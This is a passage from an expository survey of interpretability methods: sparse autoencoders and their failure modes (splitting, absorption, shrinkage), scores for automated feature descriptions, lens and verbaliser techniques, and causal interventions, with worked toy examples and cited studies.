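Training adjusts the directions and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

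The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much error is traded for less activity. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could reconstruct activations perfectly in countless ways, most of them with many latents active at once. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the writing direction, prevents training from halving the penalty by halving every $z_i$ and doubling every $d_i$, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

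Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels by running the network on ordinary text, recording its activations and fitting the SAE to them. Afterwards they look up the passages that activate a latent most strongly and write down what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to do it. Barez and colleagues trace the technique to work from the 1990s that used sparse coding to model how biological neurons might represent images.

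### Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known application, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Newer models and kinds of SAE have since replaced both, but the study is still a good illustration of what the method finds and misses.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes on activations from halfway through the model. The activations came from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

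| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Latents for San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

Some of the live latents are very specific. One responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge, including descriptions in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in computer code. It activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions. A third activates on the name of a function that adds numbers, even if the function does so only by calling another function.

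The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. Chemical elements almost always had a latent if the training text mentioned them often, but not if it mentioned them rarely. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern for cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

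A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Whether New York City appears as one feature or a combination of two therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the training loss is "only a proxy" for what they wanted, interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. They had no correct answer against which to check the trade-off between error and activity. When they tried a different form of the penalty, their proxy measures improved but the latents became harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify.

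### What the penalty rewards

The layer of eggs and cubes shows how the proxy can go wrong. A red egg has the activation (1, −1). Suppose two dictionaries have four latents each, all with writing directions of length 1. The first has a latent for each property, pointing along the axes: red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), cube (0, 1) and egg (0, −1). The second has a latent for each kind of object, pointing at the corners. Its latent for red eggs, "regg", is (0.71, −0.71). Both dictionaries rebuild all four kinds of object exactly.

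| Dictionary | How it rebuilds a red egg | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Properties | 1 × red + 1 × egg | 2 |
| Objects | 1.41 × regg | 1.41 |

The property dictionary follows two sides of a unit square, a total length of 2, while the object dictionary follows the diagonal, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. The lengths are the same for the other three kinds. Since the errors are equal, the object dictionary has the lower loss. This would be true even if the rest of the network used colour and shape separately, because the loss has no term for the rest of the network.

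Object latents reduce the sparsity penalty more when objects have more properties. An object with $k$ properties at right angles has a penalty of $k$ with property latents and $\sqrt{k}$ with an object latent. But representing every combination of ten two-valued properties takes 1,024 object latents, compared with 20 property latents. A small dictionary therefore has to rely on general latents, while a larger one has room for the more common combinations.

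### Splitting and absorption

This helps explain feature splitting, in which a general latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary, as with the San Francisco latents. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a small l, both easy to recognise. Whether one latent or two is better depends on the purpose. But splitting makes it hard to say that an SAE has found *the* features of a layer, because the features it finds depend on the dictionary size the researcher picks. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary would have one latent per data point, like the list of twenty pictures.

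Absorption comes from the same reduction in penalty and causes more trouble. Suppose the layer represents only purple eggs, at (0, −1), and red eggs, at (1, −1). One latent writes "egg", and the second could write "red" or "red egg". The penalty for a purple egg is 1 in either case, but the penalty for a red egg is 2 with "egg" and "red" together and 1.41 with "red egg" alone. To get the lower penalty, the "egg" latent has to stay inactive on red eggs, which its encoder can do by subtracting the first coordinate from its reading. The latent then looks like an egg detector but never activates on red eggs.

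Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, first produced it in a toy setting with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then made one rare feature occur only alongside a common one. The common feature's latent stopped activating whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

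Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One latent appeared to represent "starts with S" and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It did not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell "short", but a separate latent for that word did. The second latent's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

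Absorption appeared in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This makes latents less reliable as detectors. A latent for deceptive statements could fail to activate on a whole type of deception because the dictionary has a more specific latent for that type, and the examples that activate the general latent most strongly would not reveal the gap.

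### Newer decompositions

Researchers have since changed most parts of the recipe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Several of the new designs correct shrinkage, a distortion in which the sparsity penalty makes the values of active latents too small. If a single active latent should have the value $a$ but has the value $z$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE would give a red egg a value of 1.31 instead of 1.41. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing separately whether a latent is active and how active it is. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active latents for each input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for every latent and penalise the number of active latents instead of their total activity.

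None of these changes removes the advantage of object latents, because one active latent is still fewer than two. Matryoshka SAEs address this more directly by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones and training each to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. A general latent in the smallest dictionary therefore cannot stay inactive on inputs that a more specific latent outside it would cover. On Gemma 2 2B, this cut a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but the dictionary explained two percentage points less of the variance. This large improvement has so far been shown only for first letters. On board-game networks, where researchers know the correct features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

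End-to-end SAEs are trained by putting the reconstruction back into the model and penalising changes in the model's output, rather than penalising errors in every part of the activation equally. In one comparison, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single direction along which activations varied a lot. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs hardly changed the output, except at the first token. An end-to-end SAE that was also trained to reproduce later layers' activations had two latents around that direction.

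Transcoders model a step of computation rather than the activations at one point. They use a sparse dictionary to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, which makes it easier to trace how latents in one layer affect those in the next. Crosscoders can read and reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, which suits features that are spread across layers.

Even these methods learn their latents from activations. Sharkey and colleagues object that activations are what a network's mechanisms work on, and that the mechanisms themselves are in the weights. Weight decomposition, also called parameter decomposition, therefore splits the weights into components, with the aim that only a few of them matter for any one input. In the layer of eggs and cubes, suppose the next layer scores the names regg, rube, blegg and blube, in that order, with the matrix on the left. It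 splits exactly in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\\-1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\-1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\\0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\\0&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\\-1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first split has a component for colour and a component for shape, and every picture needs both. In the second split, one component distinguishes reggs from blubes and the other distinguishes rubes from bleggs. A red egg at (1, −1) needs only the first component, because the other gives it a score of zero for every name. A rule favouring few active components would therefore select the second split. Moving from activations to weights gets closer to the mechanism, but the researcher still has to decide what makes one split better than another. According to Shi and colleagues, weight decomposition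 has also been demonstrated only on a smaller scale than activation dictionaries so far.

### The case for starting without labels

The main argument for this approach is that a network may not organise information the way people do, as with the angles in modular addition. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that image models tend to recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape. In their other example, a language model 1% the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people can, so it is probably not doing what people do when they read.

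Researchers trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello and looked for features such as "black has a piece here". This was a reasonable guess, but the network instead represented whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. The two descriptions carry the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe for black pieces is harder to fit because the feature changes sign after every move. Templeton and colleagues cite this case and remark that dictionary learning would not have assumed the wrong feature. That is fair, but researchers found the right one by training probes on better labels, so the case is stronger evidence against bad labels than for SAEs.

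In one study, researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have forgotten it. Among the latents active just before the reply was one for inner conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum value, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. They might not have thought to build a probe for inner conflict beforehand. Each new probe also needs its own labelled data, whereas one expensive training run gives millions of latents that researchers can search with a few prompts.

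The dialogue *koan divining alien datastructures from ram activations* starts from a similar thought. Explorers find a working alien computer and can watch its memory change, but they don't know what it is doing. The computer uses a data structure that no human has invented, so a list of human concepts would not contain it. The dialogue does not treat this as a reason to decompose the memory readings without labels, though it may sound like one.

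The dialogue's main example is a hash table, which stores each item at a location computed from the item by a scrambling function. The same data can leave a different pattern in memory each time the program runs, because the scrambling may use a new random seed and the computer may assign the program a different region of memory. A person might recognise a hash table if they already know about them, but could otherwise collect correlations for a long time without arriving at the idea. The dialogue recommends working with computers, since that is how people came to invent such structures.

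An unlabelled method can find the right parts even if the researcher has no concept that describes them. The multiplication network is a small example. Discrete logarithms made its activations readable, but the idea of using them did not come from the activations.

### Human assumptions in unlabelled methods

Critics also doubt that starting without labels is as free of human assumptions as it seems. The penalty on activity is one such assumption, and the difference between penalties of 2 and 1.41 shows that it can determine what the features are. Nina, an interpretability researcher, objects in a forum post that sparse coding finds the best encoding under "some prior we think sounds suitable". Nina argues that training shaped the activations for the later components that read them, not for a human reader. Nina would instead treat each block of weights as a channel and look for the small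 part of its input that affects its output.

A second assumption is that each feature is a single direction. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane, and swapping activations within that plane changes the model's answers to simple questions about days. An SAE can only use single directions, so it would describe the circle as several separate features. Shi and colleagues note that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, so it is unclear whether the SAE's description would be wrong.

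The training data also affects which dictionary is favoured. A purple egg has a total activation of 1 in the property dictionary, which needs only "egg". Its total is 1.41 in the object dictionary, which combines 0.71 of "regg" with 0.71 of "blegg". If more than about 59% of the training pictures showed purple eggs, the property dictionary would have the lower average total, even though the network had not changed. Something similar happens in practice. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

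People then openly bring human concepts back in when they name the latents. When people looked at the examples that most strongly activated the same direction in BERT, a 2018 language model, they gave it very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. People can also find plausible meanings for random directions. A researcher with no word for what a latent tracks will probably use the closest word they have, or label the latent "unclear".

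The usual reply is that these assumptions are much more general than a label. Assuming sparsity and linearity does not mean assuming anything about bridges, coding errors or inner conflict, so the results can still be surprising. Researchers can also easily vary the penalty, the dictionary's size or the training text and see which latents still appear. End-to-end SAEs already take some account of how later layers use an activation. A latent's name is a hypothesis, and further tests can reject it if it is misleading.

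This reply works if SAEs are a way to generate candidate features. It is a much weaker defence of the claim that a dictionary lists the network's own units. That claim is true only if the network organises its features in the way that minimises the penalty, and splitting and absorption are good reasons to doubt that it does.

### How far the two starting points differ

Researchers who start without labels still depend on them to check their work. Chanin and colleagues knew that the "starts with S" latent should have responded to "short" because they had a spelling rule and a labelled probe. The probe outperformed the corresponding latents in every SAE they tested on Gemma 2 2B. Templeton and colleagues needed a list of boroughs to discover that features for 40% of them were missing.

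Researchers can also build a dictionary entirely from labels. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-2 had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Earlier work had identified the relevant properties. For each value of each property, the researchers subtracted the overall average activation from the average for that value and used the difference as a dictionary item. This labelled dictionary passed tests of whether it preserved and controlled the model's behaviour. SAEs trained on sentences from the task performed nearly as well. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though the researchers had spent less effort tuning them.

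Probes and SAEs are still prone to different mistakes. A probe cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. An SAE can, but the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, and the sparsity penalty partly determines the boundaries of the latents it finds. The better choice can depend on the data available. Templeton and colleagues took the few examples they had used to find certain latents and subtracted average activations to get directions for the same concepts. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the latents succeeded. The directions came from only a handful of examples, while the SAE had already been trained on millions of tokens. Templeton and colleagues did not claim that the SAE would keep its advantage over probes trained on proper datasets.

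## Features that can be described in words

One of the field's most common tests counts a feature as meaningful if a short description predicts when it is active. The feature can be a neuron, an SAE latent or any other direction. For example, the description "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" predicts that a latent will respond to a guide to San Francisco's sights but not to a cake recipe, and either prediction could be wrong. The description has to be short because a list of every passage that activates the latent would also predict its activity. Templeton and colleagues applied this test to their averaged directions and could not interpret them from the texts that activated them most.

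### Human ratings

A person can apply the test by reading passages that activate a latent to different degrees, proposing a description of what they have in common, and scoring how well it fits. The rating is blind if the rater doesn't know whether the passages come from a latent or a neuron. Otherwise, a rater who hopes SAEs work may look harder for a pattern in the latents' passages.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which helped make SAEs popular, used blind ratings to compare how interpretable neurons and SAE latents were. The network was a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and the main SAE split their activity into just over 4,000 latents. A rater scored neurons and latents on a 14-point scale, using passages from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it,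 while the median latent scored 12. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and a very small model.

Human rating is too slow for the larger dictionaries that followed. At one minute per latent, a rater would need about 22 years without a break to rate the live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) surveyed this work in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and found that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in neighbouring fields. They attribute this to the cost and difficulty of labelling units that respond to several things, and to a tradition of writing explanations for experts.

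Barez and colleagues recommend a more practical test in which people predict what a model will do on new inputs, with and without an explanation. The difference in their accuracy measures the explanation's value. This test identifies explanations that people find convincing but cannot use.

### Automated scores

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the rater with two language models. The first reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description. The second, called the simulator, gets only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

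$$\text{simulation score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Only about 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 described scored 0.8 or higher.

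Predicting a value for every token is expensive, so many researchers now ask yes-or-no questions instead. In the detection test, a language model reads a description and a mixture of passages, and picks out those that should activate the latent. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{detection score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

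Because the two shares are averaged, a judge who always answers "no" scores only 0.5, however rare the active passages are. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with particular tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. This tests location more strictly than detection does, since a judge can pass the detection test by recognising a passage's general topic.

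A score depends on the whole procedure as well as on the latent. A low score can mean that the latent has no short description, that the model writing the description missed it, or that the model applying the description made mistakes. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high simulation score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at recognising patterns. The descriptions vary with the prompt and the model that writes them.

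### Strong and weak activations

Descriptions usually come from the passages that activate a latent most, which may be a small and unusual part of its activity. Suppose a researcher describes a latent as "coffee" and tests it on 100 passages:

| Passages | Number | Real activation | Prediction from "coffee" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About coffee | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No obvious common theme | 40 | 2 | 0 |
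| Others | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the detection test uses only the ten strongest passages and ten inactive ones, the description scores a perfect 1. If the test uses all 100 passages, the description matches just 10 of the 50 active ones and none of the 50 inactive ones, so it scores (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The simulation score on the same 100 passages, using one value per passage, is 0.95. This score is a correlation, so it gives most weight to the largest values, which the description predicts correctly. If only one passage activated the latent strongly and 49 activated it weakly, the simulation score would fall to 0.67 and the detection score to 0.51. A researcher could therefore report anything from 0.51 to 1 for the same description, depending on the score and the sample.

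In the table, the weak passages contribute 80 of the total activation of 180, or 44%. Ignoring them is reasonable if they are noise, but not if later layers respond to them. Bricken and colleagues had the same concern about their own latents, writing that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations" (quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). A unit may also represent different concepts at different activation strengths, so Feldhus and Kopf recommend methods that can give one unit several descriptions.

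The choice of passages also matters in real tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen fragments of text than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. SAE latents still score higher than the alternatives on random fragments, especially in early layers. This test probably understates their advantage, because sparse latents are active less often, leaving the simulator less to predict.

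Even random samples can mislead if they are too small. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests descriptions of single weights, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained to have mostly zero weights. It measures how much of the difference between weights' scores remains when the researchers score the weights on a new sample of text. In the sparse networks, 85 to 90% remained, so the scores mostly reflected the weights rather than the sample. In an ordinary pretrained network, barely half remained. This instability also made the ordinary networks look more interpretable than they were, and their results fell sharply once the researchers corrected for it.

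### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026) uses public SAEs and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to compare how latents behave with descriptions written by another language model. One latent, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", largely matched its description. It responded to text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly when a sentence was more closely related to coffee.

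The latent in the paper's title is a different one, near the end of the network. Its description is "references to coffee", but it activates on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Other latents failed in similar ways:

| Description | Actual behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | also activates on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | also activates on a photographer's "exposure" |
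| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | activates on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone |
| Discussions of climate change | activates on 96.67% of all tokens |

The first two latents could pass the test with better descriptions. For example, "the letters coff" is short and predicts well when the coffin latent activates. The paper presents these cases as a deeper problem, because SAEs were supposed to find human concepts, not strings of letters. That objection applies to the stronger claim that features match the concepts people use. A network that processes text in fragments may well need to represent "coff", and a correct description of that would be informative. The climate latent is harder to defend, because a description that covers nearly every token is hardly useful.

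The study also tested whether descriptions could tell similar latents apart. One layer had five latents about coffee, with descriptions ranging from café culture to coffee's cultural significance. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each description and measured how all five latents responded. The latent with the matching description responded most strongly on only two of the five lists, so the descriptions would often be a poor guide for choosing between these latents.

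These cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They show that a plausible description is not enough, and that counterexamples can be easy to find, since a few sentences about photography and funerals were sufficient here.

### A stricter language for descriptions

Some of these errors come from the ambiguity of ordinary English. "References to coffee" could mean the word, the drink or the whole subject. Boggust and colleagues therefore had a language model write descriptions in a small formal language. A *symbol* matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches "color". A *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "coloring". A *field* matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". In this language, the description of the coffin latent would be `[:symbol coff:]`, which is clearly different from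 `[:field coffee:]`.

On SAE latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, descriptions in the formal language were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English, and more consistent. The researchers described each latent five times, each time from a different sample of its activating passages, and counted how often the descriptions were identical. They matched 33.6% of the time in the formal language, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use English. The method that scored 0% wrote long descriptions (median 139 characters), so an exact match was unlikely even when the meaning stayed the same. The other English method's descriptions were not much longer than the formal ones (55 characters compared with 41), so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

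Boggust and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions helped people. They asked 24 AI experts to read a description, then write three phrases that would activate the latent and a similar one that would not. For 9 of the 12 latents, participants did at least as well with the formal description as with the English one. One latent activates on "expected to", but the English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. This led a participant to offer "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a phrase that would not activate the latent, but it did so strongly. For another latent, the English description worked better because it prompted people to write whole sentences about days of the week. The formal one led many to write only "Monday", which barely activated the latent.

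The researchers chose latents that already had accurate descriptions, so this experiment measures how well descriptions communicate, not how many latents have accurate ones. Even with precise syntax, some latents that responded to many unrelated things received long, incoherent lists of symbols.

### Describable latents in random networks

Even an accurate description may reveal little about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the real models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. The copies produce useless text, so their latents cannot reflect anything learned about language.

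A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, even when the researchers had also randomised the embeddings.

In a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so "coffee" was a different vector each time. Scores fell nearly to the level of guessing. This suggests why the random networks did so well. Random weights still process the same token consistently, so an SAE can find a direction for "coffee", and "the word coffee" correctly describes that latent. The structure comes from the text, in which most words are rare, and the random layers preserve enough of that structure for the SAE to recover. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy experiments that random layers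 make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

To look for a difference that the description scores had missed, they measured how widely each latent spread its activity over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ across its strongest examples. A latent that responds only to "coffee" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly detected one or a few tokens.

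A latent is more likely to represent an abstract concept if it responds to many different tokens and also has an accurate short description, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does. High entropy alone does not identify abstract concepts, because entropy was also high in the control with new embeddings, where the latents had no describable pattern.

The experiment undermines the inference that an SAE with a high average description score has found what a network learned. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The scores also distinguished trained networks from random ones better in some other settings. Randomised versions of the smallest Pythia model scored lower than those of the larger models, and Bricken and colleagues' automated scores had clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. Another group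 found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from chess-playing networks with trained weights than from those with random weights.

A random network could serve as a baseline for description scores, as control tasks do for probes. If the trained network scores 0.8 and its random copy scores 0.75, the 0.8 alone is misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes a related comparison between SAEs and random baselines.

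The random networks' latents are arguably real features, because preserving a token's identity is a simple kind of computation, and Heap and colleagues allow for this reading. The description test then remains valid, but it also counts features that training did nothing to create. Finding out what training produced therefore requires a comparison with an untrained network, or a test of how the trained network uses the feature.

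### Reading single activations

The methods so far describe a unit by comparing many passages. Other methods try to describe a single activation in words, without a dictionary of latents. The simplest is the logit lens. A language model ends with a matrix, $W_U$, that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token, and the logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. This can fail because the earlier layer may represent the same information along different directions.

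The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for what later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and this one records how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in the earlier activation changes slightly. Barez and colleagues give the method in two steps:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

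The first step averages the slopes over many prompts and over the current and later positions in the text. The second step uses this average to translate the activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, rescales the result (norm), and converts the token scores into probabilities (softmax).

For example, suppose the final layer has only two neurons and represents "dog" by (1, 0) and "cat" by (0, 1). An earlier layer has the activation (1, 0), and the layers in between rotate every activation a quarter turn anticlockwise. The logit lens decodes the earlier activation as "dog". The Jacobian lens applies the rotation first, gets (0, 1) and decodes it as "cat", the token that the activation will promote.

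The Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions, so it can show information that a model will use several words later. According to Barez and colleagues, it has been useful for tasks that involve planning or multi-step reasoning. But it returns single tokens, so a reading of "photo" could mean photography or the first part of "photoperiodism". It also works best in the middle of a network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers merely resemble the output.

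Other methods produce descriptions in full sentences. Patchscopes copies an activation into a different prompt, such as one that repeats a series of words, and lets the model continue the text. The copied activation may be unlike anything the model normally encounters at that point, which can distort the output. LatentQA avoids this by training a second model, a verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. In one training example, the first model is instructed to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The verbaliser receives an activation from the end of the instruction and learns to answer that the assistant will sound self-assured and victorious. Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training data, so that the verbaliser is less able to memorise superficial matches between activations and answers.

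In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to write the correct descriptions in advance. The description has the same role as the list of active latents in an SAE.

### Inferring the answer from the input

A verbaliser can give correct answers without explaining what the network is doing. In the hubris example, it might reconstruct the instruction from the activation and paraphrase it. It would then give the same answer even if the first model were about to ignore the instruction. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found severe and widespread failures of this kind in existing verbalisers.

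Natural language autoencoders have a similar loophole. The input determines the activation, so a description that repeats the input could contain everything needed to rebuild the activation. Accurate reconstruction would then show only that the description preserved the text, not that it included what the network inferred from the text.

Researchers can test a verbaliser by giving another language model the original text, without the activation, and asking it the same questions. If that model answers equally well, the verbaliser's answers are not evidence that it has access to the network's internal computation. A harder test would use two networks that read the same text but have learned different things about it, so that only the activations could reveal the difference. These tests matter most for uses such as detecting deception, where the verbaliser has to reveal something that a person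 could not learn by reading the input.

The loophole is less of a concern for the Jacobian lens, which calculates its readings from the network's own derivatives and does not train a second model to produce plausible answers. However, its readings are much cruder, because a list of tokens can only hint at a relation or plan that a verbaliser can express in a sentence. The verbaliser's extra fluency comes from a model that is also good at guessing.

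### Concepts without words

All these methods assume that existing words can describe what matters in a network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject this assumption in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*. Hewitt and Kim had themselves worked on methods for labelled concepts, Hewitt on control tasks and Kim on TCAV. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that using the nearest human word for a machine's concept loses what is distinctive about it. They propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. As a demonstration, they taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers.

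The modular addition neurons that Yip and colleagues explained could fail the usual test, even though a short formula predicts each neuron's activity almost exactly. A language model shown one neuron's strongest examples would see only pairs of numbers, and might well report that they had nothing in common. Allowing formulas as descriptions solves this case, but only because someone had already worked out the right formula.

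A low description score can therefore reflect the describer's vocabulary as much as the network. This matters more now that language models write most of the descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether these models favour simple concepts, such as city names, over relations, such as subject-verb agreement. If they do, a survey of a network's latents would make the network look simpler than it is.

People might not always be able to learn the missing concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, roughly the conjecture that people can come to understand the explanations that neural networks contain, and argues that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. The arithmetic networks give the principle a little support, since their strange features turned out to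 be familiar mathematics. But researchers chose those networks because they were small enough to solve, so they are weak evidence about large language models. Even a long series of failures would not refute the principle, because somebody might still invent the right concept later.

The principle also seems stronger than some uses of interpretability require. A researcher could learn that activity along one direction reliably precedes a certain kind of error, and act on it, without being able to say what the direction represents. Complete reverse engineering would require knowing what it represents, just as fully explaining a program requires explaining each of its variables.

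The prediction test does not depend on existing words. Researchers could give a latent an invented name, show people examples that do and do not activate it, and then ask them to sort new ones. Their accuracy would show whether they had learned the concept. For example, someone who had seen enough blue eggs called "bleggs" could recognise the next one without a definition.

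## Features that the network uses

A person can sort every example of a concept correctly without knowing whether the network uses it. Many researchers therefore add a causal test, in which a feature counts as used if changing it changes the behaviour its description predicts and little else. For example, pushing a language model's activations along the direction for French should change the language the model writes in but not its arithmetic. The definition from Barez and colleagues already includes the first half of this test.

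"The model represents colour" can mean that a probe can read colour from the activations, or that this information affects the output. In the strongest sense, it means that colour is a variable in the network's algorithm, so that when colour is set to any of its values, everything the network computes from it changes to match.

Suppose a network is given the same eggs and cubes as before but only has to classify each as "egg" or "cube". One layer still records colour in its first number (1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape in its second (1 for cubes, −1 for eggs). The next layer outputs "cube" if the second number is positive. A probe reads colour from the earlier layer without error, although colour has no effect on the output.

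### Ablation, steering and interchange

Researchers show this experimentally through interventions, in which they stop the network at one layer, replace the activation $h$ with another, and let the remaining layers run as usual. For a feature with unit direction $v$, the current reading is $v \cdot h$. The common interventions change that reading in different ways.

| Intervention | New activation | Effect on the reading |
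| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | $h + (m - v \cdot h)\,v$ | sets it to a fixed value $m$, such as zero or the average over many inputs |
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | raises or lowers it by a chosen amount $\alpha$ |
| Interchange | $h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$ | sets it to its value on another input, the source $s$ |

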